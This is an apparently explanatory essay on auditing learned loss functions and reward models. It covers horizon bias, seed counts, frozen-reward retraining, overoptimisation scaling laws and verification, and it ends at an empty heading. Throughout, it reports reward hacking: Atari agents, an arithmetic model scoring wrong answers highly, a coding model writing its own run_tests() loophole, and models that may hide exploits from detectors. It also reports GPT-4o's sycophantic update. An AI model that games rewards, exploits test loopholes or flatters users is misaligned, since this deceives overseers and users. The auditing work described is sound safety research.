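In the later paper, *Online Loss Function Learning*, Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023) write instead that losses learned offline, meaning before training and then held fixed, have a "severe" short-horizon bias. Their method, AdaLFL, keeps adjusting a loss network while the model trains. After each model update, it measures the ordinary loss on another batch and changes φ to reduce that loss. They compared AdaLFL with an ML3 loss learned from single updates. The table gives some of their test error rates.

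| Task and model | Cross-entropy | ML3, fixed | AdaLFL, adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.25% | 0.94% | 0.91% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30% | 10.15% | 8.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71% | 8.83% | 7.88% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 30.46% | 31.08% | 26.68% |

Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different tasks and horizons. On MNIST, the fixed loss does almost as well as the adjusted one, and Raymond and colleagues suggest that early and late training on that task are much alike. The gap is much wider on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. According to the polynomial-loss paper, complex models need longer trials if their learning rate drops abruptly during training. An outer loop gets much more information about training from EvoMAL's 500 updates than from ML3's single update.

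Accuracy can also hide the bias. The best polynomial losses for MNIST ended up with a shallow minimum where the model gives the correct class a score of about 0.8, and they rise again as the score approaches 1. A displaced minimum like this did lasting damage in the forecasting example, but it may not reduce classification accuracy, because an answer counts as correct as long as the right class has the highest score. The paper proposes that it could even help by discouraging overconfidence. An independent measure based on the probabilities themselves, such as whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, might still show that the displacement does harm.

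The gap between ML3 and AdaLFL doesn't isolate the effect of the bias. AdaLFL can change the scale of its loss during training, which works like a learning-rate schedule, and the models in this comparison had no schedule of their own. AdaLFL's loss network also uses a different activation function, chosen because ML3's tends to produce flat losses.

Raymond and colleagues tested this more directly by lengthening ML3's horizon on CIFAR-10 with AllCNN-C. Going from one update to 20, about the most that fitted in the memory of a consumer graphics card, lowered the error rate from 10.15% to 9.74%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.6 points. They conclude that a somewhat longer horizon doesn't remove the bias. But 20 updates are a tiny part of a full run, and the result would look much the same if most of AdaLFL's advantage came from adjusting the loss during training. Learning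 the same loss network at horizons of 1, 500 and several thousand updates would help settle the question. An evolution strategy like EPG's could do this without storing every update in memory.

The EvoMAL paper also contains evidence of this bias. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, losses from the polynomial method scored slightly better than EvoMAL's after the short trials. After full training, EvoMAL's losses gave the lower error rate, 3.29% compared with 3.43%. The same reversal occurred with AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Raymond and colleagues attribute it to the learning-rate effect described earlier, which speeds up early progress without necessarily producing a better final model.

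An auditor can't save a loss like AdaLFL's at update 10,000 and assume that it will suit a fresh model, because its shape at that point depends on the model it has been training. The fresh model has to train with the whole adjustment process running. AdaLFL's adjustments often flatten the loss near the end of training, which acts as early stopping. A flat region there may be useful, though Raymond and colleagues note that it can also end training too soon.

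### Which factor to change first

Training length is the best factor to vary first. Up to the meta-training horizon, the run repeats conditions that the outer loop has already tried, so the auditor can check that the set-up reproduces the expected performance. Any problem that appears later comes from the extra training, because nothing else has changed. Real training runs also tend to exceed the horizon, so users are more likely to depart from the meta-training regime in this way than in any other.

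After testing longer training, the auditor can change the starting point, then the settings, the model and the task, one at a time. Starting from well-trained models takes little extra compute, because the long runs have already produced them. Settings need their own tests, since DiscoPOP failed at values of β that its search had never used. Once the auditor knows the effect of each change, they can combine changes in a few runs to look for faults that appear only when two changes are made together.

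### How far to extend training

A test of twice the horizon may be far too short. Suppose a disturbance of one millionth grows by 1% with each update. It is still less than four millionths at update 128, and at update 256, twice the horizon, it is about 13 millionths, which is too small to look unusual. It reaches 1 at update 1,389, so a test as long as the RandomHopper test, which ran for 1,536 updates, would catch it.

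The planned length of real training is a better guide to how long to test than any fixed multiple of the horizon, which could miss a slower disturbance. An auditor could train for at least twice the planned length and at least ten times the horizon, recording results at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the horizon and so on. These multiples are a rule of thumb. Recording at doubling intervals takes little extra computation because one long run supplies all the measurements. A pass applies only up to the length of the longest run, which the loss's documentation should state.

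### How many seeds

A random seed fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data. If a fraction p of runs fail, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

| Share of runs that fail | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

The EvoMAL results come from five runs for each task and model. That is enough to compare averages when the differences are large, but it would often miss a failure that affects one run in ten. An auditor can begin with five long runs and stop if several fail. If none fail, the auditor should continue to at least 29 runs before calling failures rare.

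These seeds all test a single learned loss. Another run of the outer loop could produce a loss with different faults, so a claim about the method requires several learned losses, each used to train its own set of fresh models.

The auditor should also look at every run's curve. Houthooft and colleagues plotted the mean of 20 runs, the range covered by the middle half of the runs, and five individual curves. If one run crashed, its curve would fall outside the middle half and might not be among the five shown, and the mean would fall by only a twentieth of that run's drop.

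### Telling a bad minimum from instability

When performance falls after the horizon, four controls help to identify the cause. Each compares runs that share the same model, data and seeds.

| Control | Exploitable minimum | Ordinary instability |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the learned loss before and after the fall | The same or lower after | Usually higher after |
| Restart just before the fall with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many updates | Performance falls again | The fall shrinks or disappears |
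| Start from a good model and train on the learned loss with small steps | The model gets worse | The model stays good |
| Train for equally long on a trusted loss | Performance holds up | Performance may fall too |

The first control is the simplest, but it needs care in reinforcement learning because the value of EPG's loss depends on its memory and on the experience the policy has collected, both of which change during training. The auditor should therefore score the earlier and later policies with the same memory contents, each on newly collected experience. Because the reward helped choose φ, the audit also needs an independent measure, such as whether people watching the robot think it hops properly.

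Reducing the learning rate without adding updates would prove little, because the model might not have moved far enough to reach the fault. Large steps can also skip over a bad minimum, as they did for a forecast that started with an error of 6 degrees. If the model reaches the same bad result at several small learning rates, the shape of the loss is probably the cause.

Starting from a good model gives the most direct evidence. In the short-horizon example, the learned loss has a slope of −1.2 at an error of zero, so descent immediately pushes a perfect prediction towards an error of 0.3. Squared error would leave it at zero. In a large network, the auditor can produce a good starting model by training on a trusted loss, then switch to the learned one. The auditor should reset the optimiser's running averages at the switch, and should also train a second copy that has the same reset but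 stays on the trusted loss, to check whether the interruption itself does any harm.

The run on a trusted loss also exposes overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. If the model overfits with both losses over the same number of updates, the learned loss is probably not the cause. The trusted loss needs its own tuned learning rate, because otherwise a difference in step size could be mistaken for a difference between the losses.

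A run may also stall without getting worse, as happened with the greedy schedules of Wu and colleagues. The quickest check is to raise the learning rate from the point where progress stopped. If progress resumes, the gradient still points in a useful direction and the steps had become too small. If the gradient is almost zero and the model still performs badly, the auditor has found either a flat region or a spurious minimum, which the curvature measurements described earlier can distinguish.

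## Retraining from scratch against a frozen reward model

Evolved Policy Gradients trained thousands of fresh policies to learn its first RandomHopper loss, and the loss still failed in longer runs. Many reward models have had less testing than that, because developers often train a reward model alongside a single policy and collect new human judgements as the policy changes, so no second policy trains on the finished reward model. (With a language model, the policy is the model itself.) An auditor can freeze the reward model and train a new policy against it to look for an exploitable minimum, which for a reward model is behaviour that earns a high learned reward but scores badly on the independent measure.

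### How a reward model and a policy adapt to each other

When the policy finds an exploit, people rate it poorly, and the next version of the reward model scores it lower. People can't label behaviour the policy never produces, so the reward model's scores for that behaviour are extrapolated. The policy has also been trained against many versions of the reward model, and it may retain good behaviour learned from an early version that training against the latest one would no longer produce.

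A hypothetical policy with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, illustrates the second effect. It starts at (0, 0) and should reach (1, 1). The first version of the loss is (w₁ − 1)², which moves the policy to (1, 0). The second is (w₂ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₁, so w₁ stays at 1 and the policy moves to (1, 1). The final policy is at the target and has zero loss, but a fresh policy trained from (0, 0) on the final loss alone ends at (0, 1).

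Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues found this effect in real models in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022). Bilevel optimisation runs an outer loop around an inner loop. After every outer update, the inner model either restarts from scratch (a cold start) or, with far less computation, continues from where it was (a warm start). The researchers used both methods to compress 10,000 labelled pictures into a single synthetic picture with an adjustable label. The outer loop changed the synthetic picture so that a simple classifier trained on it would do well on the originals. They then trained a new classifier on the final warm-start picture.

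| Original pictures | Cold start | Warm start, original classifier | Warm start, fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30.7% | 90.8% | 12.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 33.2% | 88.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 50.3% | 10.2% |

Each dataset has ten classes, so the fresh classifiers' accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. The synthetic picture and its label had kept changing during the warm start, and the original classifier had learned from the whole sequence. In a smaller experiment with two synthetic points, Vicol and colleagues also retrained on every intermediate pair of points. No single pair was enough to train a good classifier, so going back to an earlier checkpoint would not have solved the problem.

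The effect requires a training objective with many equally good solutions, which is usual for large networks. If the inner problem is strongly convex, it has only one solution, and Vicol and colleagues show that a warm start trained to convergence then gives the same answer as a cold start. Dataset compression is also only an analogy for reward learning. Reward models usually train on old labels as well as new ones, so the last version can retain much more of the history than one picture can. Vicol and colleagues also mention an earlier study of learned training settings in which a model retrained from scratch did better than the original. Whether a given reward model will fail therefore has to be tested by experiment.

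### New Atari agents on old reward models

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the early experiment on retraining against a frozen reward model. An agent first imitated recordings of an expert playing one of nine Atari games. It then trained on a reward model, a network that estimated the reward from the screen. The reward model learned from labels, each a judgement of which of two clips, about 1.7 seconds long, was better. The fullest schedule used 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more as the agent improved. In most of the experiments, a program with access to the game's true score supplied the judgements.

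Ibarz and colleagues tested their finished reward models by freezing the one from the most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained jointly with their reward models, even though a fully trained reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the training curves show the learned reward rising as the true score collapses.

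Choosing the most successful run gave no protection, because a run's success measures how well the reward model worked for the agent trained in that run. Checking the reward model directly on that agent's play could also mislead. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the program's labels agreed well with the true reward on the play of a successfully trained agent, but the comparison covered only the parts of the game that this agent visited.

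The published curves show one new agent per game, so they establish that the exploits exist but not how often a new agent finds them. The true score also isn't a strictly independent measure, because it supplied most of the labels. Comparing the reward model with the score can show that the two differ, but not whether the score was right. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a human labeller penalised the character's death, while the game's score does not.

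### When a frozen reward model was good enough

Freezing a reward model can also protect a policy. If a reward channel can be tampered with, a reward model that keeps learning from it will learn to reward the tampering. The main method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) decides whether the agent should learn from each new experience by forecasting the resulting policy and scoring it with the agent's current estimate of reward. The paper also includes a baseline without forecasting, to measure how much the forecasting contributes. This baseline fits a reward model to early data that contains no exploits, freezes the model, and continues training the policy against it.

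With ten seeds per task, this baseline did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including all three simulated robots. In one of the robot tasks, an arm could earn a spurious bonus of 50 by holding still in a small region for 15 steps. Random early movements were very unlikely to trigger the bonus, so the reward model was frozen before it could learn that the region was valuable.

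The two failures were in small grid worlds. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and the agent is penalized for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The early data came from a version with the supervisor always present. In the full task the supervisor is missing half the time, so the reward model is applied to situations it was not trained on. True performance collapsed, and nine of the ten seeds did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent. The reward the agent received rose well above anything that real watering could earn, while true performance fell.

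A third problem is that averages can almost hide a rare failure. In one of ten runs on Ant, a four-legged robot, the agent's predicted reward rose far above any achievable value while its true performance collapsed. The other nine runs did well enough to keep the average close to that of the agent trained on the true reward. Ten seeds are too few to be confident of catching a failure this rare.

Each of these policies started from the same early training as the reward model rather than from scratch, so the baseline tests whether a policy can safely continue training against a frozen reward model. This is an easier test than the Atari one.

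### Wrong sums with high scores

Exploits are easy to understand in a puzzle with a checkable answer. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to reach a target number by combining a few whole numbers with arithmetic. After supervised training, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types. They then trained a reward model on the language model's answers, which a program had marked.

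The reward model at first looked excellent on familiar types of puzzle. When it picked one of five answers that the language model produced for each puzzle, accuracy was 60%, close to the 61.9% a perfect judge would have reached. On unfamiliar types of puzzle, with 20 answers to choose from, accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 26.9% for a perfect judge. Picking from a few ordinary answers is a mild form of optimisation, and doing so on familiar puzzles did not reveal the problems that appeared later.

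Training the language model on the learned reward with PPO raised its accuracy for about 2,500 steps, then pushed it below where it had started. With no limit on how far the model could move from its original behaviour, accuracy soon fell to zero. When asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 6, the model wrote 6 × 3 = 18, 7 − 3 = 4, 18 + 4 = 22, which the reward model scored 3.28. Its answer for 3, 7, 4 and 2 came to 23 and scored 4.20. PPO with the true reward kept improving accuracy throughout, so PPO alone doesn't explain the decline.

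The printed examples don't show whether the reward model scores the wrong answer, at 3.28, above a correct answer to the same puzzle. One correct answer scored 6.03, higher than either wrong one, but it was for a different puzzle, and a reward model trained on comparisons within a puzzle has no reason to use the same scale for all puzzles. To find out, an auditor would need to score a correct answer to the same puzzle, such as 7 × 3 = 21, 6 − 3 = 3, 21 + 3 = 24, and compare the two scores.

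### Curves against a gold reward

Most tasks have no program to mark the answers, and asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward. The design became the standard way to measure how far a policy can safely optimise a learned reward:

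1. A starting policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model, with 6 billion parameters, marks the better one in each.
2. A smaller proxy reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trains on 90,000 of these judgements.
3. The experimenters optimise a policy against the proxy alone.
4. They score the policy with both models at each stage and plot the scores against its distance from the starting policy.

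The distance is computed from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π_start(y)] over answers y that the optimised policy writes. Here π(y) and π_start(y) are the probabilities that the optimised and starting policies give to y. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical. Since the starting policy wrote the answers used to train the proxy, the distance also roughly measures how far the optimised policy has moved away from the labelled answers the proxy was trained on.

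Gao and colleagues used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other kind was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The fitted constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the distance can be calculated from n using KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d = 2.43. The table also gives gold rewards calculated using invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

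| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2.5 here, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results of later tests up to n = 60,000.

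A gap between the two scores doesn't prove that the proxy has an exploitable minimum. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for high proxy scores also selects for high noise. When the noise and the gold reward have equal variances, only half of the improvement in the proxy score reflects a higher gold reward. But the gold reward still rises with the proxy under this kind of noise. If the gold reward falls instead, that is evidence of a more serious fault, or at least of noise with a much less well-behaved distribution.

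KL is a poor scale for comparing optimisers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an auditor comparing the two should also plot gold score against proxy score. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but had no measurable effect on the gold score, so it worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

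### What later work changed

The fitted formulas also fit results outside the original experiment, but those results don't single out one curve shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. The paper uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well.

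Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave higher gold scores and less decline, but they couldn't find a simple rule for how α and β changed with it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the largest KL allowed and M is the number of comparisons.

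Their argument assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply. The first is that staying within K of a policy that ignores reward limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so on average the policy can't do better than the best relevant answer, whose expected reward is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

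Suppose p is 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is 3.6σ and the useful KL budget is 6.4. With 3 million, the limit rises by about a sixth, to 4.2σ, and the budget rises to 8.7. Any movement beyond the budget adds risk with no possible gain.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. An auditor can use it to question a training plan before any retraining, because a KL budget far above log M is hard to justify. But the rule describes the best achievable result, and the theory is little help in predicting how bad an exploit can be. The theory treats answers outside the comparisons as average, so a policy that drifts into them only loses its gains, whereas the puzzle-solving model ended up worse than it began.

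Even a perfect fit to the gold reward doesn't test the gold model for faults, because the proxy learned from that model's labels. The spread of rewards also matters, along with distance and accuracy, because Razin and colleagues showed that it affects how fast a policy moves.

### One retraining run is weak evidence

If an auditor trains one fresh policy against a frozen reward and sees no exploitation, that proves little. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the best evidence of this so far. Its reward is a coding test with a loophole rather than a learned model, so the results concern how policies discover exploits, not how reward models go wrong.

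In the main version, the prompt tells a language model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its program, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own run_tests(), and it gets full reward if its program passes. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit this loophole. They recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes. A recipe includes the starting model, the order of the prompts, the number of answers sampled per prompt and the learning rate.

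The same starting policy reached the onset at very different times under different recipes. Training on easy prompts first tended to make the onset earlier, as did sampling more answers per step. If one answer in 1,000 uses the loophole, a step that samples 256 answers has a 23% chance of including at least one exploit, which training can then reinforce. With 1,024 answers, the chance is 64%. The rate of exploitation before training predicted the timing of the onset poorly, since a policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start could take much longer to reach the onset.

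Repeated runs of the same recipe also varied. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The average error was 24%, and for one recipe it was 45%. The error was zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because most or all of its runs never reached the onset and so counted as having it at the final step. If so, an auditor who used only that recipe could have passed a reward that fails under the others.

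SimHack is a small simulator that predicts the onset of exploitation for new training recipes. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11% on average. They also used it to pick prompt orders that would delay exploitation, and in real training the onset came 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders. An auditor could instead use the simulator to find the recipe most likely to expose an exploit quickly, and use that recipe for the expensive retraining runs. The simulator can't discover unknown exploits, because it learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the exploits.

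### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If the checks before release have the same fault as the rewards, that fault can reach the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published its own account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

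The account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

This can happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 2 on the primary reward and 0 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 1 and 3. If the total reward is the primary score plus λ times approval, the flattering answer gets the higher total once λ exceeds one third. Auditing each signal separately would miss this, so the auditor has to freeze and test the exact combination that training will use.

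OpenAI also blamed its checks. Its offline evaluations looked good but didn't measure sycophancy, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial was a weak check on the reward because user approval had helped to produce it. The testers' impressions were more independent.

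### Adding exploits to the training data

The obvious repair is to label the exploits that a fresh policy finds and train the reward model on them. Ibarz and colleagues report that this works while the agent and the reward model train together. When an agent began to exploit the reward, its behaviour appeared in the clips being labelled and was marked down, and the score recovered. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

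But the frozen reward models had already been through this process. Each had received thousands of labels on its own agent's behaviour, and new agents still found exploits in three of the nine games. The repairs had worked for the agent whose behaviour prompted them. An auditor who repairs a reward model should therefore train another policy from scratch against it, since the old one may just have learned to avoid the states where it was penalised.

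Removing one exploit can also leave the next best in place. For example, a reward model might give a good answer 5 and have three exploits, worth 9, 8 and 7. The first policy trained from scratch finds the exploit worth 9. After the repair, a second policy finds the one worth 8, so the reward model looks no safer even though the repair worked. Recording how much more learned reward the best exploit gets than a good answer in each round would show whether the repairs are making progress. In this case the gap shrinks from 4 to 3 to 2. If it stays level or grows, the new labels are probably not generalising, or the retraining is creating new faults. The reward models must be put on a common scale before comparing the gaps, because training on preferences leaves the scale arbitrary.

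The theory of Aouad and colleagues doesn't determine how many labels a repair needs, because it assumes that whoever chooses the comparisons knows nothing about the rewards. Repairing a reward model involves deliberately choosing answers that it has overrated. Labels on those answers could help far more than labels on random ones, which raise the ceiling only logarithmically.

Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post reporting that reward hacks and loopholes in training environments had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. The post's claim covers environments as well as learned rewards, but both go through the same cycle of discovery and repair.

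Another approach is to keep the policy's answers similar to those labeled for training the reward model. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of −40 to any answer containing a token to which the original model assigned too low a probability. Accuracy no longer dropped to zero immediately, but it still declined after about 2,500 steps, so there must have been exploits among fairly ordinary answers.

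Some developers add an exploit detector to the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that models may then learn to hide their exploits from the detector. The detector also stops being an independent measure once it helps set the reward, as does any judge whose verdicts become training labels. An auditor who plans several rounds of repair needs to reserve at least one measure that none of the repairs use, and apply it only to the policies trained after the last repair.

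## What it means when an audit finds nothing

An auditor who has repaired a reward model several times may train one more policy against it and find no exploit. There may be no exploit left that a policy could reach, or the search may have missed one. The auditor can estimate the probability of a miss, but the estimate depends on assumptions that are easy to violate.

### Counting clean runs

The (1 − p)^N formula for random seeds also gives the chance that N independent runs all miss a bad minimum, where p is the fraction of starting points that lead to it. For the forecasting loss L(r) = r²(1 − r²/20)², training with small steps leads to a bad minimum when the starting error is more than 2.58 degrees in either direction. If starting errors follow a standard normal distribution, p is 0.98%, so the chance that every run misses is 37% for 100 runs and 5% for 300.

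The auditor doesn't know p, so they have to infer a limit on it from the number of clean runs, N. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, which the forecasting loss would just meet.

This limit applies only to starting points drawn the same way as the audit's. If users' models start with errors twice as large (a standard deviation of 2), about 20% of runs go wrong instead of 1%. The runs must also be independent. One network that predicts 300 days counts as one run, because all the days share its parameters.

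A stronger optimiser can also break the limit. Suppose the users train 1,000 forecasts and keep the one with the lowest learned loss after 30 updates with a learning rate of 0.1. The chance that at least one ends at 4.47 is 99.995%. The users will normally keep a forecast that ends there, because L curves four times as sharply there as at zero, so descent settles faster and reaches a lower loss in the same number of updates. Selecting forecasts this way means that a fault affecting one run in a hundred affects almost every forecast the users keep.

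The auditor can choose better starting points than the users' own. If the starting errors are spread evenly from −6 to 6 and the steps are small, 57% of runs end at a false minimum, and the chance that four runs all miss it is only 3%. This wider sample finds the fault quickly but doesn't show how often users will meet it. It also becomes less useful as the number of predictions grows. If a bad region covers half the range of each of 20 predictions, it takes up about a millionth of the space, and the auditor would need about three million random starts for a 95% chance of landing in it.

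### Minima that gradient descent can't find

These calculations assume that a run starting in the right place will reach the minimum. Adding a small ripple, 0.01 sin(1000r), to L would change its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10, whereas the original slope between 2.58 and 4.47 is never steeper than about 2.5. Gradient descent with tiny steps would stop in the nearest ripple, and with larger steps its direction would be close to random. If L were instead constant from 2.6 to 4.2, a prediction that started at 3 would stay there, although an optimiser that takes random steps could still cross to the minimum at 4.47. An auditor should therefore count a run that stalls at a high loss as inconclusive, not clean.

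This mistake is well documented in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, whose designers had argued that they would resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but did not remove the examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

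The gradients failed for three reasons:

- Some defences included a step with no usable derivative. One turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, and its designers' attack left the classifier 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero under the same limit on changes to the image.
- Others were random. One switched off neurons by chance, so the gradient from a single draw was misleading. Averaging over ten draws gave a usable direction, and accuracy again fell to zero.
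- The rest passed the image through a long chain of computations, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or explode. One such defence had a claimed accuracy of 46%, which an approximate gradient reduced to 9%.

Learned losses can have the same features. For example, AutoLoss-Zero's formulas can take the largest value in a block of pixels, and the loss in Evolved Policy Gradients has a memory and depends on randomly sampled experience.

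The auditor can use several of the paper's warning signs to check the gradient search. Random sampling of 100,000 or more points shouldn't find failures that a gradient search misses. For a learned loss, the auditor can compare the lowest value found by gradient descent with the lowest found by random sampling or an evolution strategy. If the method without gradients finds a lower value, the gradient search isn't working. The auditor can also widen the search region. The wider region contains the narrower one, so its true minimum can't be higher, and if the search returns a higher value, it has failed.

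Random restarts help when a search converges to a poor local optimum, since each start explores only one basin. The auditor should keep increasing the number of restarts and steps until the results stop changing. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed for convergence, and they object to claims of robustness that depend on limiting the attacker's computation. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but an attack that optimised over the defence's full range of random choices cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

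An auditor should combine the results of different searches for each starting point. If one search finds a fault from half of the starting points and another finds it from the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they show that the fault can be reached from every starting point.

Even a large search can miss a narrow fault. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small classifiers to make mistakes on 260 chosen inputs while resisting gradient attacks everywhere else. An attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a separate suite of attacks together missed 206 of the planted mistakes, although each input had only 10 to 75 numbers. On the two classifiers where the researchers measured how narrow the faults were, changing each number by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right answer.

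These mistakes were hidden on purpose, so a typical learned loss may be easier to search. But if a developer repeatedly fixes whatever a gradient search finds, the remaining faults may be similarly hard for the search to find. To test the search, the auditor can add a narrow false minimum to a copy of the loss and count how often the search finds it.

### Proving that a region is clean

No amount of sampling can rule out a fault that is narrow enough. A proof can, if the auditor limits it to a bounded box of predictions. (Some losses need no search for dips because their formula excludes them, like the Bregman family.)

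Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose the auditor wants to prove that no error between 1 and 4 degrees has a loss of 0.4 or less. Over that range:

1. r² lies between 1 and 16.
2. 1 − r²/20 lies between 0.2 and 0.95.
3. The square of that bracket lies between 0.04 and 0.9025.
4. L, the product of the first and third ranges, lies between 0.04 and 14.44.

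The lower limit of 0.04 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It combines the smallest r², which occurs at r = 1, with the smallest bracket, which occurs at r = 4, and no single error produces both.

Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting any range that fails and calculating new limits for each part.

| Range of errors | Lower limit on L | True lowest L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 | split |
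| 1 to 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.90 | proved |
| 2.5 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.64 | split |
| 2.5 to 3.25 | 1.39 | 2.35 | proved |
| 3.25 to 4 | 0.42 | 0.64 | proved |

Five calculations prove the claim for every error in the range, including those that no grid would contain. L depends only on r², so the proof also covers errors from −4 to −1. If the auditor extends the range to 6, the claim is false, and branch-and-bound can find a counterexample by also testing the midpoint of each part. After one split at 3.5, the midpoint of the upper half is 4.75, where the loss is 0.37.

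The same method works on a loss network, one layer at a time. If a layer computes y = Wx + b from inputs between l and u, its lowest possible outputs are

W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The looseness builds up through the layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, a first layer might compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and a second might add the results. The total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it has lost track of the cancellation.

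A tighter method, CROWN, avoids much of this by expressing its limits as linear functions of the original inputs. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate limits with plain intervals, the final lower limits moved by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network and up to 792 on a six-layer one. The looser limits were still valid but would rarely prove anything.

Verification time grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each of d inputs into ten parts gives 10^d boxes. At a million boxes a second, checking them all takes one second for six inputs, almost 12 days for 12 and about 32,000 years for 18. Branch-and-bound is usually far faster, because it can verify a large box in one calculation. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and a verifier that always reaches a definite result can take exponential time.

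### What verifiers can handle now

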